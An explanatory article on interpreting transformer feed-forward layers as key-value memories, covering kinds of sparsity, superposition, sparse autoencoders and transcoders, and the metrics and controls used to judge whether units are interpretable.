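# Interpretability of Sparse Activations and Key-Value Memory Layers in Transformers

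## Feed-forward layers, key-value memories and the kinds of sparsity

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token position as a vector of numbers, and passes those vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer moves information between positions. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately through a wide hidden layer and adds the result back to that position's vector, called the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that feed-forward layers contain two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so an account of what a model computes has to cover them.

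Interpretability researchers look for parts of a network that a person can describe one at a time. In a feed-forward layer, the obvious candidates are the hidden units, or neurons, but many of them respond to unrelated kinds of text. One proposed remedy is to build the layer sparsely, so that only a few of its parts are active on any one token, in the hope that each part then has a narrower function. Whether this works is an empirical question, and it is confusing because people use "sparse" for several different designs.

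### The layer as a memory

Leaving out bias terms, a feed-forward layer computes

$$FF(x) = f(xK)V$$

Here x is the vector at one token position, written as a row. Each column of the matrix K is a *key* and each row of V is a *value*, with one key and one value per neuron. The function f acts on each number separately. In the original transformer f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Written out neuron by neuron, the same formula is a weighted sum:

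$$FF(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Neuron i takes the dot product of the input with its key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Applying f to this dot product gives the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies each neuron's value by its activation and adds up the results.

Geva and colleagues compare this formula with an older design, the neural memory, which has the same two matrices but applies a softmax to the matches, turning the scores into positive weights that sum to one. This normalisation is the only difference, and it matters for interpretation because a softmax can raise one memory's weight only by lowering others, while any number of feed-forward neurons can be strongly active together. In the 16-layer model they studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so the output combines roughly 400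 to 2,000 values. The formula also doesn't show whether real keys pick out recognisable patterns, so Geva and colleagues had to ask people to annotate them.

A layer with four neurons is small enough to work by hand. Take the input x = (1, 2) and ReLU as f.

| Neuron | Key | Match | Activation | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
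| 3 | (−1, 0.75) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (2, 3). A top-K rule with K = 2 keeps the two largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This removes neuron 3, and the output becomes (1, 2). Neuron 3 had the smallest activation of the active neurons, but its value is long, so its contribution has length 1.41, more than neuron 1's.

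So ranking neurons by activation does not rank them by influence. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this in one variant by multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's value vector before ranking. In the example, this rule keeps neurons 2 and 3 and gives (1, 3), which is closer to the true output but still wrong. Length is also an imperfect measure of influence, because a long contribution can point in a direction that later layers barely use.

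### Gated layers, and why their zeros disappeared

Few current language models use the plain ReLU layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested a family of replacements that compute two matches per neuron and multiply them. The variant that caught on, SwiGLU, is

$$FF(x) = (\mathrm{SiLU}(xG) \odot xU)V, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (SiLU also goes by the name Swish.) The layer now has three matrices instead of two, and Shazeer cut the number of neurons to two thirds, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count level.

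SwiGLU is still the most widely adopted gated form, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Shazeer offered no explanation for why SwiGLU works so well, crediting "divine benevolence", and the reason remains poorly understood.

Gated layers can still be read as key-value memories. Each neuron still has one value, but its activation is SiLU(x·g)(x·u), so its key is now a pair of vectors, g and u. Because x·u can be negative, the activation can be strongly negative, unlike that of a ReLU neuron. If x·g is 3 and x·u is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts about 5.7 times its value from the residual stream. A description of what such a neuron "promotes" therefore covers only its positive activations. A top-K rule for a gated layer must also specify whether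 it selects the largest signed values or the largest magnitudes.

The bigger change for sparsity is that SiLU has no flat region, whereas ReLU maps every negative input to exactly zero. SiLU maps −1 to −0.27 and −5 to −0.03, and outputs zero only when its input is zero. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) found that 94.8% of activations were exactly zero after ReLU and 0.0002% after SiLU, in models with 1.5 billion parameters. Their SiLU model has 28 layers of 8,960 neurons, so the SiLU figure works out to about one exact zero in the entire network for every two tokens.

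Many of the activations are small, though. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) reports that about 70% of the inputs to SiLU in LLaMA-2 are negative, which leaves the corresponding outputs close to zero. These outputs can still reach about −0.28, however, and the other factor can magnify them. A better test is to delete the small activations and measure the loss in accuracy. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma3, Llama 3.1/3.2 and Qwen2.5 in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. They kept the largest activations by magnitude, zeroed the rest, and looked for the highest share of zeros at which a model retained 99% of its benchmark accuracy. Of the vectors inside the layer, the products that multiply the values tolerated the most deletion, and larger models generally tolerated more than smaller ones. The tolerable share also varied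 considerably between tasks, so a neuron that is unnecessary for one benchmark may matter for another.

Exact zeros may be compatible with good performance. In Shazeer's comparison, the plain ReLU layer reached a log-perplexity of 1.677 (lower is better), SwiGLU reached 1.636, and a gated layer that keeps ReLU reached 1.645, so most of the gain came with the gate rather than the smooth function. Later comparisons disagree on how much the smooth function adds. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports equivalent loss for SiLU and ReLU in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with slightly better task accuracy for SiLU, while Lomeli and colleagues found a clear gap in loss, 2.122 against 2.161.

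Lomeli and colleagues also found that a large fraction of the neurons in their ReLU model were dead, with keys of almost zero length and no activity on any input. Dead neurons are a reason to be suspicious of high sparsity figures in general, because they raise the figure without adding anything to interpret. When the researchers trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU only for the last 5% of the steps, the dead neurons disappeared and the share of zeros fell to 79.9%.

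### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated concepts, and *monosemantic* if it responds to one. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Features are properties of the input that the network represents as directions in its activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The network can therefore store the extra features, although its features then interfere with each other somewhat. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks.

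One of their models must represent five features in two dimensions. When the features are always present, the network represents only the two most important. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, it represents all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a signal of about 0.31 along each neighbour's direction. This interference is harmless as long as the neighbours are usually absent and a nonlinearity filters out small signals.

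"Sparsity" has two meanings here. Sparsity in the data, meaning that a concept seldom occurs, encourages superposition. Language is full of rare concepts, such as people whose names appear less than once in a million tokens. Architects also impose sparsity on the network itself to discourage superposition.

Superposition can make a neuron hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues argue that single neurons are still worth studying in some layers, even though a feature can be any direction, because those layers have a *privileged basis*. The residual stream doesn't have one. If we rotate all its vectors and undo the rotation in every weight matrix that reads them, the network computes exactly the same thing, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special status.

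An element-wise nonlinearity removes that freedom. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the computation depends on the axes along which ReLU operates, which are the neurons. This encourages features to align with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it.

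Elhage and colleagues saw both outcomes when they added such a nonlinearity. They trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When features were present at least 30% of the time, every neuron represented one feature. At 10%, a few neurons became slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic. At the levels in between, the same layer contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons. Many of the polysemantic neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others, so their strongest activations appear to come from a single feature, while their weaker ones do not.

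### Why sparsity should help, and how it can fail

If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, more neurons should relieve it. In an ordinary layer, however, every neuron requires computation on every token, whether or not it fires. Elhage and colleagues point out that the constraint is computation, not the number of neurons, and that a model can have more neurons without a proportional increase in computation.

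A neuron that fires for two unrelated concepts, each present on 1% of tokens, could be replaced with two neurons, one per concept. In a dense layer (one with no mechanism that restricts how many neurons are active), this doubles the computation. In an idealised layer that spends computation only on active neurons, the split adds no computation, because the number of activations stays the same, and it also removes the interference between the concepts. On this argument, superposition is useful because concepts occur much less often than neurons run, so an architecture that closes this gap should contain less superposition. Elhage and colleagues apply the argument to mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of neurons per token, but they call the idealised case too optimistic.

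Penalising activity directly can also remove superposition. In one set of toy models, adding the sum of the activations to the training loss was enough to do this, though the models fit the data less well.

None of this guarantees neurons that a person can interpret. Most obviously, nobody knows how many features a language model could use. If it could use a hundred times more features than a layer has neurons, making the layer ten times wider would still leave too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

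Even when few neurons are active, they can represent features in combination rather than individually. One of the toy models had ten features and only five neurons, and when the features were very rare, each one corresponded to a *pair* of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs. If every feature has its own pair, only two neurons are active for any one feature, so the activations are sparse, but each neuron takes part in four features and does not identify any one of them by itself. With thousands of neurons and a handful active at a time, the number of possible combinations is very large. Limiting how many neurons fire therefore does not prevent features from being represented by combinations. Training also has to favour one concept per neuron, and whether it does is an empirical question.

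People might not be able to understand what even a perfectly monosemantic neuron represents. Elhage and colleagues avoid defining features as concepts that people understand, and give the example of a protein-folding network that has found a chemical structure that chemists have no name for.

### Four things called sparse

*Activation sparsity* means that few neurons are non-zero on any one token. ReLU produces it as a by-product, and a top-K rule enforces it. The keys and values can still be dense, meaning that each active neuron may read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream.

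*Routing sparsity* occurs in mixture-of-experts models, where a small router picks which experts (blocks that each work as a feed-forward layer) process each token. If a layer has 64 experts of 1,000 neurons each and runs two of them, only about 3% of its neurons take part. All 2,000 neurons in the chosen experts can still be active at once, and if the experts use SwiGLU, nearly all of these neurons will have non-zero activations.

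A *memory layer* is sparse in the number of slots it reads. A slot is a trainable key-value pair, and Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced some of a transformer's feed-forward layers with tables of a million to 64 million slots. Given a query vector q, the layer finds the set I of the k slots whose keys match best, and combines only their values:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}(Kq), \qquad s = \mathrm{Softmax}(K_I q), \qquad y = sV_I$$

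K has one key per row here, and the layer uses a shortcut called product-key lookup to avoid comparing q with every key. The equations resemble attention, except that the keys and values are trained parameters rather than vectors computed from the surrounding text. They also bring back the softmax used in older neural memories. With the four-neuron example as a memory and k = 2, the two highest match scores are 2 and 1, the softmax turns them into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is (0.27, 0.73). The top-2 feed-forward layer gave (1, 2). The memory layer keeps the relative strength of the two matches but discards their absolute size.

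*Weight sparsity* is a property of the connections, so it is the same for every input. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one in a thousand weights were nonzero. Each neuron in these models connects to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so a person can trace its inputs and outputs by hand.

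For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task alone. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar training loss. One model used two neurons and one attention head to close a string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detected any opening quote, and the other was positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.

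That explanation is unusually complete, though the behaviour is very simple. Over the full training data, some of the components were monosemantic and others were not. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that such models are extremely inefficient to train and unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights in dense models.

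A network can have one of these properties without the others. Gao and colleagues classify mixture-of-experts models as weight-dense because almost all of their weights are non-zero. A neuron with a single incoming weight can still fire on every token. Some designs combine two kinds of sparsity. The weight-sparse models, for example, also had a mild limit on activity, with one activation in four non-zero. Evidence that one kind of sparsity makes a network easier to interpret does not automatically apply to the others.

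### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

All four kinds require training the model in a particular way. The alternative is to leave the model alone and train a second, sparse network to describe it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes a vector x of the model's activations, often the output of a feed-forward layer, and tries to rebuild it from a few learned features:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

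Its training loss, in the common form, is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

A *transcoder* has the same equations and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, feed it the *input* of a feed-forward layer and train it to predict the layer's *output*:

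$$\|FF(x) - TC(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. An SAE describes a vector at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder imitates a step of the computation.

Both of these closely resemble FF(x) = f(xK)V. The columns of the encoder matrix are keys, the rows of the decoder matrix are values, and z holds the activations. Ye and colleagues point out that a feed-forward layer already decomposes its input into feature vectors and sums them, as an SAE does. But the second network is usually much wider, and it is explicitly trained to activate sparsely.

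The transcoder's form has a practical advantage. SAE features tend to be dense combinations of very many neurons, so tracing one feature to another through a feed-forward layer means dealing with the nonlinearity of each of those neurons. Between two transcoders in different layers, the direct effect of an earlier feature i on a later feature j at the same token is

$$z_i \,(v_i \cdot k_j)$$

The activation z_i depends on the input, but the dot product of the earlier value with the later key does not, so one can compute it once and use it for every text. The same method works on token embeddings. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of one feature's key with the embedding of every token in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, found fragments such as "owsky" and "kowski" among the highest-scoring tokens, and concluded that the feature generally fires on Polish surnames. They also rated 50 random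 transcoder features and 50 random SAE features without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable.

The drawback of transcoders is that they add a layer of approximation. A finding about a transcoder feature describes the transcoder, and it applies to the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the model accurately. Findings about neurons don't require this check, because the model itself computes with them.

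## How the interpretability of a unit is measured

Whether a sparse layer is easier to interpret than a dense one depends on how we measure interpretability. The common measures apply to any *unit* that someone wants to describe, such as a neuron, a memory slot, an expert or a learned feature of an SAE. Some assess the unit's key by measuring how well a description predicts which texts activate it. Others assess its value by measuring how the model's output changes when someone changes the activation. A unit can score well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

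### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest method is to run the model over a large body of text, record a unit's activation on every token, and show a person the texts with the highest activations. The person then describes what the texts have in common, or rates how clear the pattern is. Raters may favour one method if they know which units it produced, so Dunefsky and colleagues hid this information when they compared transcoder and SAE features.

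Hiding the source doesn't help if the texts are misleading. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron seemed to share a clear pattern, but sentences from another dataset suggested a different one. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the corpora, which each cover a narrow range of possible English sentences. If a corpus contains no recipes, its top examples can't reveal that a neuron responds to recipes. They recommend repeating the experiment on several datasets.

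### AutoInterp

Automated interpretability, or AutoInterp, replaces the person with a language model and tests the model's explanation on new text. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 read texts that activated a GPT-2 neuron and write a short explanation of the neuron. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

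In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced tests with yes-or-no answers, which take less compute than predicting every activation. They recorded each unit's activations over 10 million tokens and gave a language model 40 snippets in which the unit was active, with the activating tokens marked. The model wrote an explanation of the unit, and a judge model used that explanation to classify other snippets. In *detection*, the judge predicts whether a whole snippet activates the unit, while in *fuzzing* it predicts whether the marked tokens in a snippet do.

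Suppose the explanation is "terms from legal contracts" and the test set contains 10 texts that activate the unit and 10 that don't. Using the explanation, the judge classifies 8 of the active texts and 9 of the silent ones correctly. The score is

$$\frac{8 + 9}{10 + 10} = 0.85$$

Guessing would score 0.5 on average. When Paulo and colleagues gave the judge a random explanation, the median score was 0.51, compared with about 0.75 for real explanations of SAE features.

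A score of 0.85 overstates how precisely the explanation identifies active texts, because most units are silent on most texts. If this unit is active on 1% of texts, then 1,000 ordinary texts include 10 active and 990 silent ones. At the same error rates, the judge would flag 8 of the active texts and 99 of the silent ones. Only 7% of the flagged texts would activate the unit, so the explanation is much too broad, though still informative.

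The chance level also depends on the test set. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, each unit is tested on 14 texts, of which ten are random, two contain the unit's highest activations, and two are sampled with a preference for strong activations. If none of the random texts activates the unit, a judge that always answers "silent" scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71. A score of 0.75 would therefore be mediocre on *SAEBench* but respectable on a balanced test.

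### How sampling hides other meanings

Suppose the strongest tenth of a neuron's activations all occur in legal contracts and the rest in weather reports. An explainer that sees only the strongest examples will write "legal contracts". If the 10 active test texts also come from the strongest tenth, a judge with this explanation could get all 20 texts right, for a score of 1.0. If one active text instead comes from each tenth of the neuron's range, the judge will recognise only one of them and correctly reject the 10 inactive texts, so the same neuron and explanation will score (1 + 10)/20 = 0.55.

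Paulo and colleagues found a milder case in an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B. Given only the strongest examples of one feature, the explainer described it as representing a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The explanation based on the whole range had a detection score of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for the one based on the strongest examples.

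Wider sampling can also make an explanation worse. For another feature, the strongest examples led to a clear explanation about food and leftovers, with a detection score of 0.89. Random examples led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. The sampling method made little difference to the median detection score, which was 0.72 for the strongest examples and 0.74 for random ones. But explanations of individual units can still be very wrong, so it makes sense to test an explanation on the whole range of activations even if the explainer saw only the strongest examples.

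### What an AutoInterp score leaves out

AutoInterp scores agree reasonably well with human ratings. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings of 81 explanations on a four-point scale and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection. They also found that explanations written by people scored about the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B, so the explainer's quality probably wasn't the main limit on the scores in their experiments.

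Better explanations may still be possible. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an agent proposed competing explanations and tested them with targeted prompts, which improved on one-shot explanations, including for neurons in weight-sparse transformers. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free-form prose with a structured language and obtained shorter, more consistent descriptions with similar accuracy. An AutoInterp score therefore depends on both the unit and the explainer, so scores from different explainers are not directly comparable.

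The silent texts are also often too easy. If a unit fires on the word "bank" only when it means a riverbank, few randomly chosen silent texts will contain the word, so a judge given the explanation "the word bank" would do nearly as well as one given the correct explanation. Silent texts that closely resemble the active ones would make a harder test.

The tests also need a rule for when a unit counts as active. This is simple for an SAE or a top-K layer, where most activations are exactly zero. A SwiGLU neuron is almost never exactly zero, so the experimenter has to choose a cutoff, and the score depends partly on that choice. When Paulo and colleagues scored ordinary neurons, they counted a neuron as active only on tokens where it was among the 32 or 256 most active in its layer.

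Detection and fuzzing both test a description of the inputs that activate a unit. Their most important omission is the unit's value, which can have a simple effect even when the inputs are complicated. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, although its detection score was only 0.6. They therefore added *intervention scoring*, which strengthens a unit's activation, lets the model write, and measures how much more likely the explanation becomes given the new text. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so a low AutoInterp score doesn't prove that a unit is uninterpretable.

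### k-sparse probing

Probing is used to find units that represent a labelled concept, whereas AutoInterp generates a description of a given unit. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used *k-sparse probing* to find neurons that respond to particular contexts, and Karvonen and colleagues adapted it for SAEBench. They take texts with and without the concept, average each unit's activation over the tokens of each text, and select the k units whose averages differ most between the two groups. They then train a simple classifier on those k units alone and test it on new texts.

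Many probing experiments report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that have the concept) with recall (the share of texts with the concept that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Take 1,000 test texts, of which 200 are in French, and two hypothetical layers.

| Layer | k | Texts flagged | French texts among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
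|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 150 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| A | 16 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 1 | 200 | 176 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B | 16 | 200 | 182 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

With 16 units, French is about equally easy to detect in both layers. In layer B a single unit carries nearly all of this information, whereas in layer A it is spread over several. The score at k = 1 and the gap between it and the score at k = 16 are therefore more useful here than the score at k = 16 alone. Accuracy would make layer A's best unit look better than it is, because the unit gets 0.83 and a classifier that never flags a text as French gets 0.80. F1 also has a baseline above zero, since flagging every text as French would give 0.33.

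A good score at k = 1 doesn't show that the unit is monosemantic. Layer B's French neuron might also fire on chemical formulas, and the test wouldn't reveal this unless the texts included some. The score also doesn't show that the model uses the neuron to process French, because a probe only detects a correlation. The method works only for concepts for which someone has labels.

Probing scores can also be too noisy to detect small differences. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For probing with one unit, the scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for AutoInterp and 0.004 for a newer version of the probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of five. These thresholds don't include variation from retraining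 the SAE. When Chanin trained four similar SAE designs with three seeds each, a different design scored best on the older one-unit test for each seed.

### Absorption

A unit may have a clear description and still miss cases that it should cover. *Feature absorption* is a systematic version of this problem. Suppose that one SAE feature represents mammals and another represents pigs. A text about pigs should activate both, but training penalizes activity, so the SAE can reduce the penalty by activating only one. It does this by learning "pig" and "mammal, except pigs". The mammal feature is then harder to describe and no longer detects all mammals.

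Karvonen and colleagues measure absorption with the first letters of words, because the correct answer is easy to check. They train a probe on the residual stream to find a direction for, say, "starts with S", and use k-sparse probing to find the main SAE features for that letter. They then look for words on which the probe is correct but the main features supply less of the S direction than they should. If other features make up the difference, the score for that word is

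$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of other features}}{\text{contribution of other features} + \text{contribution of main features}}$$

Each contribution is measured along the probe's direction. If the main features contribute 1 and the others contribute 3, the score is 0.75. Words without absorption count as zero in the average. SAEBench reports one minus this average so that higher values are better.

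Karvonen and colleagues found that larger SAEs generally had higher AutoInterp scores but more absorption, and that letting more features be active at once reduced absorption. Limiting how many neurons are active could similarly favor absorption in layers that are sparse by design. The absorption test covers only spelling, and it requires a model in which the probe can find first letters.

### Editing tests: RAVEL and SCR

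If two concepts have separate units, an experimenter should be able to change one without affecting the other. RAVEL tests this with facts about cities and Nobel laureates. For example, a model normally gives France as the country of Paris and French as its language. The experimenter encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with an SAE and trains a mask that selects which feature activations to copy from Tokyo to Paris. The result is then put back into the model. If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French.

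The RAVEL score averages how often an edit changes the intended attribute and how often it leaves the other attributes unchanged. If an edit changes the country in 80% of cases and preserves the other attributes in 60%, the score is 0.70. RAVEL is a causal test, unlike AutoInterp or probing. But the mask can select many features at once, so a high score doesn't mean that any single feature represents "country".

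Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, uses a deliberately biased classifier. Karvonen and colleagues train one to distinguish professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so that it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then set the SAE features most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set:

$$SCR = \frac{A_{ablated} - A_{biased}}{A_{oracle} - A_{biased}}$$

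Here A is accuracy, and the oracle is a classifier trained directly on the desired concept. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and the oracle reaches 0.95, the score is 0.10/0.25 = 0.40. Removing a few features should remove the bias only if those features contain most of the information about gender and little about profession.

SCR has done poorly when tested. Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, found that SCR scores with 500 features removed fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made the SAEs worse. With only 10 features removed, the scores still fell for two of the four SAEs. On synthetic data with known features, SCR scores with many features removed were negatively correlated with the SAE's true quality. Chanin recommends against evaluating SAEs with SCR or a related test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), so results that rely on either deserve little weight. RAVEL's combined score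 was much more stable, but Chanin couldn't check it on the synthetic data because it requires a real language model.

### Circuits: faithfulness and completeness

A description of one unit rarely explains a whole behaviour. A *circuit* is a set of units that researchers claim is responsible for a behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the correct mark. They test the claim by *ablation*, which means replacing a unit's activation with a fixed value, usually zero or its average over many texts.

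Let m measure how well the model performs the behaviour, for example by how much it prefers the correct next token to an incorrect one. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every candidate unit ablated. *Faithfulness* is the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces alone:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

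*Completeness* is measured by the opposite experiment, which ablates only the circuit. The same formula, with m(M without C) in place of m(C), gives the share of the behaviour that remains. Ablating a complete circuit leaves little of the behaviour, so a *lower* number is better in this version of the formula.

Suppose m is 3.0 for the full model and 0.5 with every unit ablated. If the circuit alone reaches 2.5, its faithfulness is 2.0/2.5 = 0.8. If ablating the circuit reduces m to 1.0, then 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 of the behaviour remains.

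Both tests are necessary because networks can contain redundant parts. If two neurons can each close a quotation without the other, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But removing that circuit from the network would leave the behaviour intact, because the other neuron can still close the quotation, so the circuit is incomplete.

These scores mean little without the circuit's size, since the full model is trivially faithful and complete. They also depend on the ablation method. If a neuron's activation is usually near 2, setting it to zero may disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the information it carries, while setting it to its average is less disruptive. A poor search method can also return a large circuit even when a small one exists. Even a small, faithful circuit could consist of units that nobody can describe.

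### Random networks with good scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on both trained and randomised versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings the AutoInterp scores were similar, even though an untrained network hasn't learned anything about language. The random versions scored lower in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger ones.

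A control experiment by Heap and colleagues suggests why SAEs trained on random networks can score well. When they replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell to about chance. In an ordinary random network, a word has the same embedding each time, and the random layers preserve enough of this regularity for an SAE to find features that fire on particular words. "Fires on the word *return*" is a correct and useful description of such a feature, but a high score doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

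Heap and colleagues also used entropy to measure how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, consistent with more abstract features, while in random models most features still activated on only one or a few tokens. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, since a feature that fires on unrelated words would also have high entropy. But it showed a difference between trained and random models that the average AutoInterp score did not.

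Karvonen and colleagues provide a partial reply, which supports probing much more than AutoInterp. They trained SAEs on two Pythia models with a billion parameters each, one trained and one with random weights. SAEs from the trained model did significantly better on probing and SCR. SAEs from the random model were about as good as, or worse than, probing the residual stream directly. But AutoInterp scores were only slightly higher for the trained model.

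*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. One baseline froze the decoder (the matrix of values) at its random initialisation. Another let each value move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A third kept the encoder's keys random. On AutoInterp, the best baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on probing with one feature, and 0.73 and 0.72 on RAVEL.

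These figures come from more than one baseline. For one SAE design, the frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing and 0.55 on RAVEL, while the decoder with limited movement scored 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on RAVEL. Korznikov and colleagues also report that fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 RAVEL comparisons.

The AutoInterp result is less surprising if the encoder is treated as keys and the decoder as values. Freezing the decoder leaves the values random, but AutoInterp tests a description of when a unit fires, which depends on the encoder. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the keys instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so AutoInterp is sensitive to random keys even though it is nearly insensitive to random values.

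A vector can also learn a good deal despite the limit on its movement. If it has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction, it can have a similarity of about 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to the starting one, far more than chance would produce in a space with 2,304 dimensions. Still, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to the learned direction, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs, which seems right.

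### Controls for comparing sparse and dense layers

Comparing two SAEs on the same model is relatively simple. Making the model's own layers sparse also changes the model, which adds other possible explanations for an apparent gain in interpretability.

The models should have equal loss, because a model that has learned less may be easier to describe for that reason alone. They should have equal width, since extra neurons could reduce superposition even without a limit on activity. They should also be trained on the same data and tested on the same texts, with the same explainer, judge and sampling rule.

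It may be impossible to match width, training data and loss all at once, because a sparse layer with the same width and training data often has a higher loss. The experimenter can make the sparse model wider or train it for longer until the losses match, but then the width or the data is no longer equal. A sensible solution is to report one comparison with equal width and data, stating the difference in loss, and another with equal loss, stating the extra width or training required.

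Each architecture also needs its own *random baseline*, which is the score of an untrained version. An untrained top-K layer already has units that fire rarely, and some of them may respond to particular words. If training raises a sparse layer's score from 0.75 to 0.80 and a dense layer's from 0.55 to 0.70, the sparse layer has the higher final score, but training has added more to the dense layer's.

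The number of *candidate units* matters most for probing, which picks the best unit for each concept. Suppose each unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a concept by accident, independently of the others. A layer with 3,000 units then has a 26% chance of at least one accidental match, and a layer with 65,000 units has a 99.8% chance. Korznikov and colleagues warn that the size of the dictionary alone can inflate probing scores in this way. A fair test would draw the same number of units at random from each layer before choosing the best. Researchers should also report how many units were dead, because excluding them can make a layer with few useful units look good.

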